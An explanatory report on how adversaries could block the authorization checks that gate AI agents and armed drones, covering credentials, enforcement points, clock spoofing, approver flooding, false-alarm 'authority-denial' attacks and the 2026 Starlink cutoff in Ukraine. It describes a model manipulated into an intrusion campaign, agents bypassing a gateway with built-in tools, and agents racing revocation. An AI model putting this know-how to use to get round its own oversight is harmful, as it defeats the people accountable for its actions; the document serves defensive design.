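# Denial of service against AI authorization systems in conflict

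## What checks that an AI system is authorized to act?

An AI authorization system confirms, before an AI system acts, that someone entitled to approve the action has approved it. Armed forces have reason to want this check for weapons, and governments for software that spends money or changes official records, because somebody has to answer for what the AI system does. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable. Such an attack on an authorization system could stop an AI system that the attacker never touches, by blocking the confirmation it needs. It could also push the owners into letting the AI system act unchecked. No publicly known attack has paralyzed an armed force in this way, so much of the evidence is by analogy with communications links, codes and registers that failed in earlier conflicts.

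Two invented examples illustrate the parts. The first is an armed drone that can find and follow a vehicle by itself but needs a headquarters' approval before it fires. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats this as the standard view. The drone falls just short of that definition because it needs approval to fire. The second example is an AI agent (a program built around a language model that acts through other software) in a finance ministry. It prepares payments to suppliers, and an official must approve each one before the money leaves.

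### One approval, step by step

The chain starts with the authority source, the person, office or institution whose approval counts. For the drone, this is a commander, whose authority comes from the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. In the ministry, part of the chain is software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of chain into five layers: the human, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tool that carries out the action (here, the bank's payment interface). In a well-built system, no layer can pass on more authority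 than it received, so a helper agent never has more than the official granted.

Suppose the commander decides that the drone may strike one particular vehicle. Software at headquarters turns the decision into a credential, a signed and usually time-limited digital record stating who or what may take which actions. To sign the record, the software combines it with a secret key. The drone carries a matching key, which it uses to check where the record came from and that nobody has altered it.

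How much should the credential pin down? Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the request that needs approval as

$$q = (id, \alpha, res, c, pid, n, t)$$

where *id* is the agent, *α* the action, *res* the thing acted on, *c* the circumstances, *pid* the version of the policy that applies, *n* a number used only once and *t* the time of validity. For the drone that might be: this airframe, one missile release, that vehicle, no civilians in view, today's rules of engagement, a serial number, the next ten minutes. They spell it out because identity settles so little. Proof that a message comes from this drone is authentication. Whether this drone may fire at this vehicle now is authorization, and neither authentication nor a general grant of authority answers that question.

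Other designs grant authority in coarser units. In *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, a grant binds one robot, one class of task and one site, so a machine cleared to work alone in a warehouse would need a different grant in a care home. A credential can also be a standing permission that covers many actions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an agent a signed "passport", and the sample passport allows charges of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Without the daily cap, an agent could pay out any sum in charges of $5,000 or less.

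The credential then has to travel over the command link, the communications path that carries orders and approvals to a unit or machine. The drone's link uses radio or satellite, and the payment agent's uses an ordinary network.

Meanwhile the AI system proposes an action. At this stage the model's output is only a request, and a verifier (a piece of software, or a chip) compares it with the credential. It runs four tests:

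- Signature: did the authority source really issue this credential?
- Scope: does the proposed action fall inside it?
- Expiry: is it still in date?
- Revocation: has the authority source withdrawn it early?

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working version for office agents. The gateway first rejects any user's message whose timestamp falls outside a window, 300 seconds by default. It then checks the signature. Finally, it confirms that the message's single-use number has not appeared before, so an eavesdropper cannot replay a genuine instruction they recorded.

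A drone with the right key and an accurate clock can check a credential's signature, scope and expiry on its own, but it needs a communications link to learn that headquarters has revoked the credential. Designers can rely on short expiry times instead, since a credential that expires in ten minutes hardly needs to be revoked. However, the drone must then receive a new credential every ten minutes, which makes it more dependent on its link.

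The last part is the enforcement point, which lets an action through or blocks it after the check. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has one component make the decision and another issue the credential. The enforcement point is separate from both, sits directly on the path to execution and contains no AI model. On the drone, it would be a circuit between the flight computer and the weapon release, and in the ministry it would be a gateway between the agent and the bank.

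The enforcement layer in *Faramesh* (2026) can defer an action as well as permit or deny it, suspending the action until a human approves or rejects it or a timer runs out. Human approval only changes the recorded state, after which the system evaluates the action again. If a bus has pulled up beside the vehicle in the meantime, the second evaluation can come out differently, provided the recorded state includes the bus. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat as open the related problem of proving that the action a machine finally executes is the one that passed the check.

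### Why the check sits outside the model

Training a model to respect its orders is not enough, because its restraint depends on its inputs, and an adversary can supply some of them. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli cites an intrusion campaign that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked actor got a capable model to do most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organizations by presenting the job as an authorized defensive exercise. A safeguard inside the model shares the model's blind spots, so Oktenli wants the binding check at the point of action, where arguments cannot affect it.

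Kodathala tested 15 current models on eight attack scenarios based on documented agent failures, running each scenario five times and counting it as failed if any run produced the dangerous action. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous action got through for any model. Kodathala admits that this result is less impressive than it looks, because the policy simply denied those tools to that caller. The result is still useful because it shows that the outcome no longer depended on which model was behind the gateway.

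Uchibeke ran a live contest with a $5,000 bounty. Attackers persuaded the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy but failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The result suggests that an outside check helps, although the two groups of attackers were comparable but not the same people, and the gap reflects the stricter policy as much as the value of the check.

An outside check does little if the agent can bypass it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools switched on beside the gateway, and the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without sending a request through the gateway. Designers therefore withhold credentials from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials for outside services, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys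 that never leave a hardware device. The equivalent on the drone is a weapon that physically cannot release unless the enforcement point closes the circuit.

Putting the check outside the model also creates a separate target. Unlike a check inside the model, an external one can be down or unreachable while the model still works. The more thoroughly designers block ways around the external check, the more the whole system's usefulness depends on that component and the connection to it. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, a negligible delay as long as the service answers. External checks also make mistakes when everything is running normally. On a banking benchmark, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven payments and account changes that served the attacker, but it also stopped one legitimate first payment to a new payee, a kind of payment that finance ministries make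 often.

### What exists in late 2026

Parts of the chain are in everyday civilian use. Uchibeke lists five agent frameworks, including the programming tools Cursor and Claude Code, with a production hook that holds every action until the policy check returns an answer. But Uchibeke acknowledges that the paper's reference software does not yet implement the outcome that passes a decision to a human, a step that both the drone and the payment agent depend on.

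Complete chains are rarer. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources dated up to mid-2026 and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and allow it to be challenged afterwards. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's scheme is a proof of concept, and they have not built some parts of it, including the circumstances *c*.

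Official standards are at an early stage too. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards institute NIST was still asking how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and a follow-up demonstration project was planned, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) recommend short-lived credentials and human sign-off for high-impact actions. They say the system's designers, never the agent, should decide which actions need sign-off, CyberScoop reported.

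Less is public about weapons. The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli objects that no built-in mechanism guarantees that anyone exercises this judgment before the weapon acts. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026 to update the directive. In November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Law at the Speed of AI* that they could find no public evidence of whether it had. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual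 defense bill in June, when the bill was not yet law.

Blycha and colleagues also offer a detailed design for something like the drone. An officer approves a mission plan that includes rules a machine can test. Before launch, the control system loads those rules onto dedicated hardware in the aircraft, which blocks any manoeuvre outside them whether or not the link is up. While the aircraft is out of contact, the mission authority lapses at limits set in the plan, and a revocation takes effect when the next message gets through. This is a form of pre-delegation, meaning authority granted in advance for use if contact with its source is lost. But the aircraft in their worked example flies search and rescue in a fictional exercise, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper, so the armed drone used here is a composite of published ideas. It is not publicly known whether any armed force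 has fielded a strike check built this way.

### Blocking an approval, as against forging or reading one

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter or fake it) and availability (users can get it when they need it). An enemy who reads the commander's approval learns which vehicle to move, and one who forges an approval gets the drone to fire at something nobody approved. Blocking attacks availability, because the approval is genuine and correctly signed but either never arrives or arrives at a drone that cannot finish checking it.

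Cryptography does a great deal to protect the confidentiality and integrity of messages but hardly anything to protect their availability. Encryption hides a message and a signature exposes tampering, but neither ensures that the message arrives. A forger has to steal or break a key, while someone who only wants to block an approval needs no key and doesn't have to understand the traffic; radio noise may be enough. Good protection against forgery can also make blocking more damaging, because an enforcement point that accepts only a valid signature will not accept a spoken approval over a backup radio, even in a familiar voice.

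Blocking messages can also lead a drone to act without authorization. If headquarters withdraws its approval and the withdrawal never gets through, the drone still holds a credential that passes every test it can run alone. It may then carry out a strike that the commander had tried to call off.

NSPM-11 treats availability as a separate goal. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. The technical papers discuss availability less. The adversary in Uchibeke's threat model can plant hostile text, take over a helper agent, present valid credentials and manipulate the details of a request, but the model does not include an attack that cuts off the authorization service. Uchibeke's design handles an outage with a default, a rule set in advance for what happens when the check cannot be completed.

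When the authorization check is unavailable, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system allows it. Uchibeke makes fail-closed the standard setting and lets operators choose fail-open during development or migration, with a note in the log. A system can also switch to a degraded mode, which permits only some actions while the check is unavailable. For example, the drone may keep watching the vehicle or fly home but may not fire, and the payment agent may keep preparing payments but cannot send them.

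## How could an adversary block the check?

An approval gets through only if the authority source, the signing keys, the command link, the clock, the verifier and the human approvers all work at the same time, so an attacker can block it by stopping any one of them. Even without an attacker, if each of these six parts works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all six work together only 99.4% of the time. The chain then fails for about 52 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single part. An attacker can do more damage than these random failures by choosing the weakest part and the worst moment.

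### What can fail along the chain

An enemy can make the authority source unavailable by killing or isolating the commander, or by creating doubt about who is in command. Armed forces plan for a deputy to take over when a commander is lost, and the software has to allow for this too. If nobody loaded the deputy's key onto the drone before launch, the drone will reject the deputy's approval, even if it is lawful. The finance ministry has the same problem when a new official starts work and the gateway still lists the old one.

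Headquarters also needs its secret signing key. A hardware device that never releases the key protects it from thieves, but a fire or a missile can destroy the only copy. Spare copies solve that problem but give thieves more places to look. A suspected theft can do as much harm as the key's destruction, because headquarters has to stop trusting every credential signed with that key, including the genuine ones. It must then get a new matching key to every drone, possibly over a link that is under attack.

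The command link is usually the most exposed part, because radio signals cross open space and cables cross unguarded seabeds. Blocking one direction can be enough, since headquarters won't know there is anything to approve if the drone's request never arrives. An adversary can also block only part of a network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide to networks that check every request for access, warns that an attacker could block the traffic of one branch office or even a single remote employee. Headquarters may be slow to notice that it has lost contact with a few drones if most of the others are still reporting.

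A drone needs an accurate clock to check whether a credential has expired. It would typically set that clock from satellite navigation signals or over its link, and an enemy may be able to block or falsify both. Blocking them has little effect for months, because an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day. It would take almost six months to drift outside the 300-second window that Kodathala's gateway allows. A false time signal is more serious. If it moves the clock two hours ahead, the drone treats good credentials as expired, and if it moves the clock two hours back, the drone accepts credentials that have already expired. A fail-closed drone that loses power and restarts without the correct time also has to reject everything until its clock is set.

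A verifier on board the drone is hard for an adversary to reach, but a central one is easier, and its failure stops everyone who relies on it at once. NIST recommends running copies in several places, which "mitigates the risk but does not eliminate it", and notes that a hosting company can accidentally take the service down.

Google had an accident of this kind on June 12, 2025. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes explained that Google's Service Control system handles authorization, policy and usage quotas for every request that outside programs make to Google Cloud. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which reproduces Google's first account, an invalid quota update spread worldwide and the system began rejecting requests. The disruption lasted three hours. Google bypassed the faulty check, which restored most regions within two hours, but one region took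 much longer because its quota database became overloaded. The outage also took down the service that Google uses to announce outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Google later promised to redesign Service Control so that it fails open, according to a copy of its report posted by its customer Ventrata. Google could bypass a quota check without much danger, but the owner of an armed drone would find it harder to justify bypassing the check on its weapon.

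Human approvers can also become unavailable. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as if it were a computer application and examines ways to attack it. An attacker can flood the software that helps overseers understand the AI system, leaving them unable to judge what they see. If they work far from the AI system, an attack on their network stops them from intervening. The paper also covers bribery and coercion, mainly as ways to make overseers do something forbidden, but a bribed official could also leave a request unanswered.

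An attacker may not need any access to overload the check. Suppose the ministry's official can review 30 payments an hour and the payment agent normally submits 20. If an attacker sends in enough plausible false invoices to add another 40 an hour, the queue grows by 30 an hour. After four hours, a new genuine payment has to wait another four hours for review. If requests expire after a set time, many will expire unread. Without a time limit, the official will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. *PECR* (2026), which describes a scheme for deciding which flaws in a company's network to fix first, acknowledges a related weakness in its security analysis. A valid source could send enough contradictory reports to exhaust the human analysts, and the paper leaves a limit on reports per source to future work.

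### Setting off the system's own alarms

Some authorization systems automatically reduce an agent's permissions when something looks wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's authority depends on current evidence that the agent can be trusted with it. For example, a market crash may expose a trading agent to conditions in which its owners never evaluated it. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval for each order, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy.

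An adversary can trigger false alarms so that the system withdraws its own permissions. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. The attacker doesn't have to forge an approval or block a message, and every component may be working as designed.

One feature of the design could spread the damage. The system keeps a counter, the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. Each approved action *q* carries the epoch in which the system approved it, written $\epsilon_q$, and the enforcement point applies the rule

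$$\epsilon_q \neq \text{Epoch}_t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Deny}(q)$$

where $\text{Epoch}_t$ is the current value. In Shajari's example, an order approved in epoch 41 sits in a queue while new evidence cuts the agent's trading limit and moves the counter to 42. The enforcement point rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again.

Voiding an agent's approvals when its authority changes is sensible if the evidence for the change is true. But a single false alarm that changes the agent's authority also voids all of its approvals still in transit. Lifting the alarm voids any approvals issued in the meantime, because restoring authority also changes it. If approvals take five minutes to travel from the officer to the weapon and an attacker can make the authority change every four minutes, every approval will be void before it arrives. The enforcement point also rejects approvals whose version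 it cannot verify, so an attacker could get a similar result by cutting the enforcement point off from the current version count.

Shajari's countermeasures are corroboration (a second source must confirm an alarm), thresholds, and an audited procedure for restoring authority. Corroboration and thresholds also slow the response to real alarms, because the system must wait for confirmation of those too. Shajari tested the overall scheme on a simulated trading agent, so the results give little indication of how often false alarms would get through in a war.

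How easily an attacker could fake an alarm depends on what triggers it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses systems that degrade themselves automatically when they detect a signal, and compares faking a signal with suppressing one. Suppression often means jamming, which may be easier than fabricating an authenticated message. With physical sensors, faking can be the easier of the two, because giving a radar or a seismic detector something to find may take less effort than hiding something from it completely. On that reasoning, an authority-denial attack is more likely to work by fooling sensors and behavior monitors than by forging signed messages.

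An accident in China suggests that behavior monitors are easy to set off. *SoK* (2025) describes reports from December 2025 that the Doubao AI phone, which has a built-in agent that can tap the screen for its owner, had caused many WeChat and Alipay accounts to be frozen. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets and flash-sale goods, and it tapped so much faster than a human could that it triggered the services' bot defenses. The agent had its users' permission, and nobody was trying to lock them out.

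### Why no design removes the problem

Spare keys, extra links and several copies of the verifier can make outages rarer, but designers still have to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact.

Suppose headquarters approves a strike at noon and the link to the drone fails at 12:05. The approval might still stand, or the commander might have withdrawn it at 12:06, after an ambulance arrived. The drone has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule that uses those messages produces the same action. If the drone fires, it may do so after the commander called off the strike, but if it waits for confirmation, it may give up a strike the commander still wants.

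Computer scientists describe this as a trade-off between consistency (every part of a system works from the latest information) and availability (every part responds when asked). In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that a system cannot guarantee both when its network is partitioned, meaning split into parts that cannot communicate. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of this in 2002, now known as the CAP theorem. The theorem applies to shared data, which includes whether an approval still stands.

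Headquarters has the same problem when it sends a revocation and hears nothing, because it cannot tell whether the drone has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for office agents, which can pass work to helper agents and schedule tasks for later. Its threat model includes network partitions of unlimited length and uncooperative agents that keep renewable credentials or race to finish an action before the cancellation arrives. The paper's guarantees depend on assumptions, such as that every action passes through a registered checkpoint. Where those assumptions fail, the paper relies on vetting and audits and does not treat missing evidence as success. In the ministry, that last rule would mean not taking a helper agent's silence as proof that it has stopped preparing payments.

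Expiry times make the choice less stark. If credentials last an hour, headquarters knows that the drone's permission will run out an hour after its last renewal even if the revocation never arrives, provided the drone's clock and enforcement point still work. Until then the drone might act on a revoked permission, and afterwards it must stop even if the commander still wants it to act.

### How long should a credential last?

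Suppose a credential lasts 60 minutes and headquarters renews it every 10. When the link fails, the last renewal was up to 10 minutes ago, so the credential has between 50 and 60 minutes left, or 55 on average. If the unit gets a new credential as soon as the link returns, a 30-minute outage causes no idle time, while a 3-hour outage leaves the unit idle for an average of 180 − 55 = 125 minutes.

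More generally, let *L* be the lifetime, *R* the time between renewals and *D* the length of the outage. An outage shorter than *L* − *R* stops nobody. For an outage at least as long as *L*, the average stoppage is

$$S = D - L + \frac{R}{2}$$

Long credential lifetimes are a risk if an enemy captures a unit and keeps the revocation from reaching it. The unit then stays authorized until its credential expires, which can be up to *L* (an hour in this example) after headquarters revokes the credential.

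| Lifetime | Renewal | Average stoppage, 30-minute outage | Average stoppage, 3-hour outage | Average stoppage, 12-hour outage | Longest a captured unit stays authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | every 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 171 minutes | 711 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | every 10 minutes | none | 125 minutes | 665 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 hours | every 10 minutes | none | none | 485 minutes | 4 hours |
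| 24 hours | every 10 minutes | none | none | none | 24 hours |

When an outage lasts longer than the credential, each minute added to the credential's lifetime prevents a minute of stoppage but gives anyone who captures the unit up to a minute more to use it. The right lifetime therefore depends on how often outages and captures happen, and on how much harm each minute of stoppage or enemy use does. A surveillance drone that the enemy often jams and seldom captures can reasonably carry a long credential. A weapon that might fall into enemy hands needs a shorter one. But the enemy will adapt, because if a force moves to 24-hour credentials in response to jamming, capturing one of its units becomes more useful.

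Short lifetimes also mean more traffic. A unit that renews every two minutes exchanges five times as many messages as one that renews every ten, and each transmission gives the enemy another chance to locate it.

A force would stop more suddenly than the averages suggest. Suppose 1,000 drones with 60-minute credentials renew at evenly spread times, and the link to all of them fails at once. After 50 minutes all of them still work, after 55 about half do, and after 60 none do. An attacker therefore has to block the link continuously for 50 minutes before any drone stops, and for another ten to stop them all. When the link comes back, all 1,000 drones request new credentials at once. Headquarters should probably expect this surge to cause delays, since an overloaded database also slowed Google's recovery.

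### Who would want to do this?

Blocking a check leaves the drones intact, so it suits an adversary who mainly wants to stop an opponent's forces from functioning. Chinese military writing describes this goal at length, and Engstrom (2018) examined it for RAND, a US research organization, in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has come to see war as a clash between "operational systems", according to the passage quoted in The National Interest's *China's New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces*. On this view, a side can lose because its system no longer works, even if much of its army survives.

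Engstrom, in The National Interest's *China Has Big Plans to Win the Next War It Fights*, traces the idea to the PLA watching US-led coalitions win the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War without having to annihilate the Iraqi or Yugoslav forces. Freese (2025), in *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, writes that the PLA has since refined the concept but kept its underlying principle.

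Command is one of the main targets. Slides by Wuthnow for the US National Defense University list the key systems as command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and support. The enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system cannot function, as long as one's own still can. A report by the US military's Joint Staff, quoted by the website OODA Loop, says China plans to target the "linkages and nodes" that hold a networked force together.

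A server that issues credentials to drones would be an obvious node, and the command link an obvious linkage. But the doctrine predates AI authorization systems, so applying it to them is an inference. Much of the English-language account also consists of American analysts' readings of Chinese texts. Wanting to fight this way also doesn't mean being able to. A later RAND study, *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*, found significant gaps in areas essential to such warfare, according to the synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's site.

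Others besides China have this motive. Ditz and colleagues expect foreign governments to attack human oversight, whether or not they are in open conflict, and criminals to attack it for ransom. A criminal who froze the ministry's payments could demand money to release them.

### What does an intrusion cost?

A jammer needs a transmitter in the right place. An attacker would often have to break into a network to reach the signing service, a central verifier or the approvers' computers, which has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI is changing this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack without human help. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company's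 network. It had been through a security design review and had no planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median cost and time of a success were $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

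Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

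The $168 covers only the use of the model, so it understates the cost of disabling an army's authorization system. It leaves out the cost of getting the first foothold, which may be the hardest step against a military network with no connection to the internet. The test also did not measure whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage. An attacker who wanted to block approvals on the first day of a war would need to do all three, perhaps after months of waiting. The result does show that an attacker already inside a well-defended network can now find an unplanned route through it for less than the cost of a day of a specialist's time.

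Safeguards on OpenAI's public models may keep this ability from some attackers for a while. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision, and in 2025 these trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal evaluations. In 2026 AISI found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

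Some adversaries may be able to block the check without breaking in, by pressuring the company that runs the communications network or supplies the AI model. These companies can often withdraw what they provide, as the restrictions on the satellite internet service Starlink in Ukraine showed.

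## What happened when Starlink access was cut in Ukraine?

The closest wartime test of this kind of denial came in early February 2026. SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, began checking every terminal (the dish and modem that connect a user to the satellites) in Ukraine against a list of approved devices. Terminals missing from the list stopped working, and Russian units that had come to rely on smuggled ones lost them almost overnight. In October, Ukraine had the same kind of trouble when its drones began to lose their satellite links whenever they flew too fast. Neither SpaceX nor the US government took responsibility.

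### How Russian units came to depend on smuggled terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*, Russian front-line troops were getting terminals through smugglers in Central Asia and the Persian Gulf as early as 2023. They streamed drone video to headquarters well behind the front, where commanders watched it live and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) explains that the Russian army's own digital command network still did not fully work after years of testing and hundreds of billions of rubles.

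Ukraine could not simply ask SpaceX to cut off all Starlink service along the front line. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half had come through official channels, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Sales records alone would not have distinguished a terminal that a Ukrainian platoon had bought for itself from one that Russian troops were using.

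In the fall of 2025, a Russian unit called Rubikon began putting Starlink antennas on cheap Molniya-2 drones, which could then hunt moving targets 20 to 80 kilometers behind Ukrainian lines. On January 27, 2026, an attack on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, reportedly by drones steered over Starlink, killed six people. Two days later, Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defense minister, said his team had contacted SpaceX, according to *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026).

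### From a speed limit to an approved list

SpaceX started with a speed limit, which was in force by January 31. Lapaiev puts it at 75 km/h, while The Insider, Kolomychenko and Meduza all give 90. According to Meduza, a terminal that stayed above 90 km/h for two minutes restarted itself, so a drone operator lost the picture and the controls in mid-flight. SpaceX could impose the limit before anyone had compiled a register, because it only had to detect that a terminal was moving as fast as a strike drone. Ukraine flies fast drones too, but Meduza (2026) explained in October that its terminals kept working because they had access to the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

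Fedorov then announced the approved list on February 2, and Ukrainian users had to register to stay connected. Soldiers submitted their terminals' details through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians used the state services portal or a government service center. Individuals could register one terminal online, but anyone with more had to bring them in, which made it harder for collaborators to register terminals remotely for the Russian army.

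SpaceX in effect withdrew permission from everyone and gave it back only to users the Ukrainian state vouched for. This avoided the difficulty of identifying every Russian terminal, but it shifted the burden to Ukraine's own users, since any unregistered legitimate terminal would lose service along with the smuggled ones.

Accounts of the cutoff give dates from February 1 to February 5, mostly because they refer to different steps. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, confirmed the speed restrictions on February 1, and Fedorov made his announcement on February 2. Russian military bloggers reported on February 4 that front-line troops had lost access. The Polish research institute OSW says in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* that SpaceX cut the signal to unregistered terminals on February 5. The disconnection itself therefore happened on February 4 and 5, several days after the speed restrictions.

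The cutoff also disconnected unregistered Ukrainian army terminals in some places, according to a Ukrainian soldier quoted in TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. The list of registered terminals was updated only once a day at first, so a unit that registered just after an update could wait almost 24 hours. Some soldiers had paid for their terminals themselves and feared that registration was a first step toward confiscation. But OSW reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, the defense ministry adviser responsible for the issue, said the cutoff had caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered in time.

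### What did Russian forces lose?

Ukrainian officials made some of the most dramatic claims. The government's strategic communications center wrote on February 5 that command of Russian troops at the front was "virtually paralyzed" and that assaults had stopped. Beskrestnov called the cutoff a disaster for the enemy. Both had reason to exaggerate. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that a Russian assault group of 12 had died under fire from its own side after communications broke down, but TWZ could not verify this.

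Russian complaints are better evidence, because supporters of the war had little to gain from inventing a failure. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, called the result a "hellish mess". The propagandist Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had gone back to its 2022 level, and another war blogger reported that most command posts had no video feeds. A mobilized soldier who runs his own channel made a milder comparison, to early 2023. These accounts describe command that was slower and had less view of the battlefield. Russian units could still reach one another by radio, although The Insider quotes a complaint that the enemy was listening in.

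The figures for fighting on the ground are harder to interpret. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on February 1 and no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8. But February 1 was unusually busy compared with the January and February average of around 180 a day, and the count had already fallen before SpaceX disconnected the unlisted terminals.

The Insider reports that Ukraine also retook more than 200 square kilometers in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions in less than a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to a calculation based on data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank. A more conservative estimate is 49 square kilometers. NATO officials credited the Starlink shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, and The Insider acknowledges that several causes may have combined.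 OSW reports that some Ukrainian sources disputed how much of the territory Russia had held before the offensive.

The same OSW report gives strong evidence that the cutoff did not paralyze Russian forces as a whole. They gained ground in several places that week, which would have been unlikely if their command had collapsed. They captured Shakhove, a key town north of Pokrovsk, after months of fighting. They also advanced southeast of Sloviansk, took more neighborhoods in central Kostiantynivka and recovered part of what they had lost in Kupiansk.

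The cutoff most clearly affected the drones that had prompted it. Rubikon had been posting videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines since late 2025, but The Insider found that it had posted none since the start of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. Other drone attacks continued. OSW cites a Ukrainian count of 1,399 Russian drones between the evening of February 3 and the morning of February 10, including 870 of the long-range Shahed type. A standard Shahed doesn't need a link to an operator because its crew enters the target coordinates before launch. The cutoff therefore did more damage to weapons that needed contact with a person during flight than to those fully programmed before takeoff.

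### How did Russian forces adapt?

Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defense minister, said the loss of the terminals had not affected the drone troops, but even pro-war bloggers dismissed this as stale public relations. Some independent analysts also expected limited damage. Kolomychenko predicted "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", because the army still had radio networks and fiber-optic cable behind the lines. The Insider also judged that Starlink could be replaced, but cited Ukrainian estimates that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command.

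Substitutes began to arrive within days. On February 9 Beskrestnov announced that Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. He said it was also making more use of a mesh network to guide its drones, in which radios relay signals to one another. Other units laid cable, chained Wi-Fi antennas together or went back to wired field telephones.

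These replacements were worse for combat. The Yamal satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Troops complained that wind or snow knocked the large dish out of alignment, and that its size showed the enemy where they were. A Ukrainian expert told The Insider that such dishes often gave away company and battalion command posts. Setting one up also required a code that the soldiers could find only on the internet, which they needed the dish to reach.

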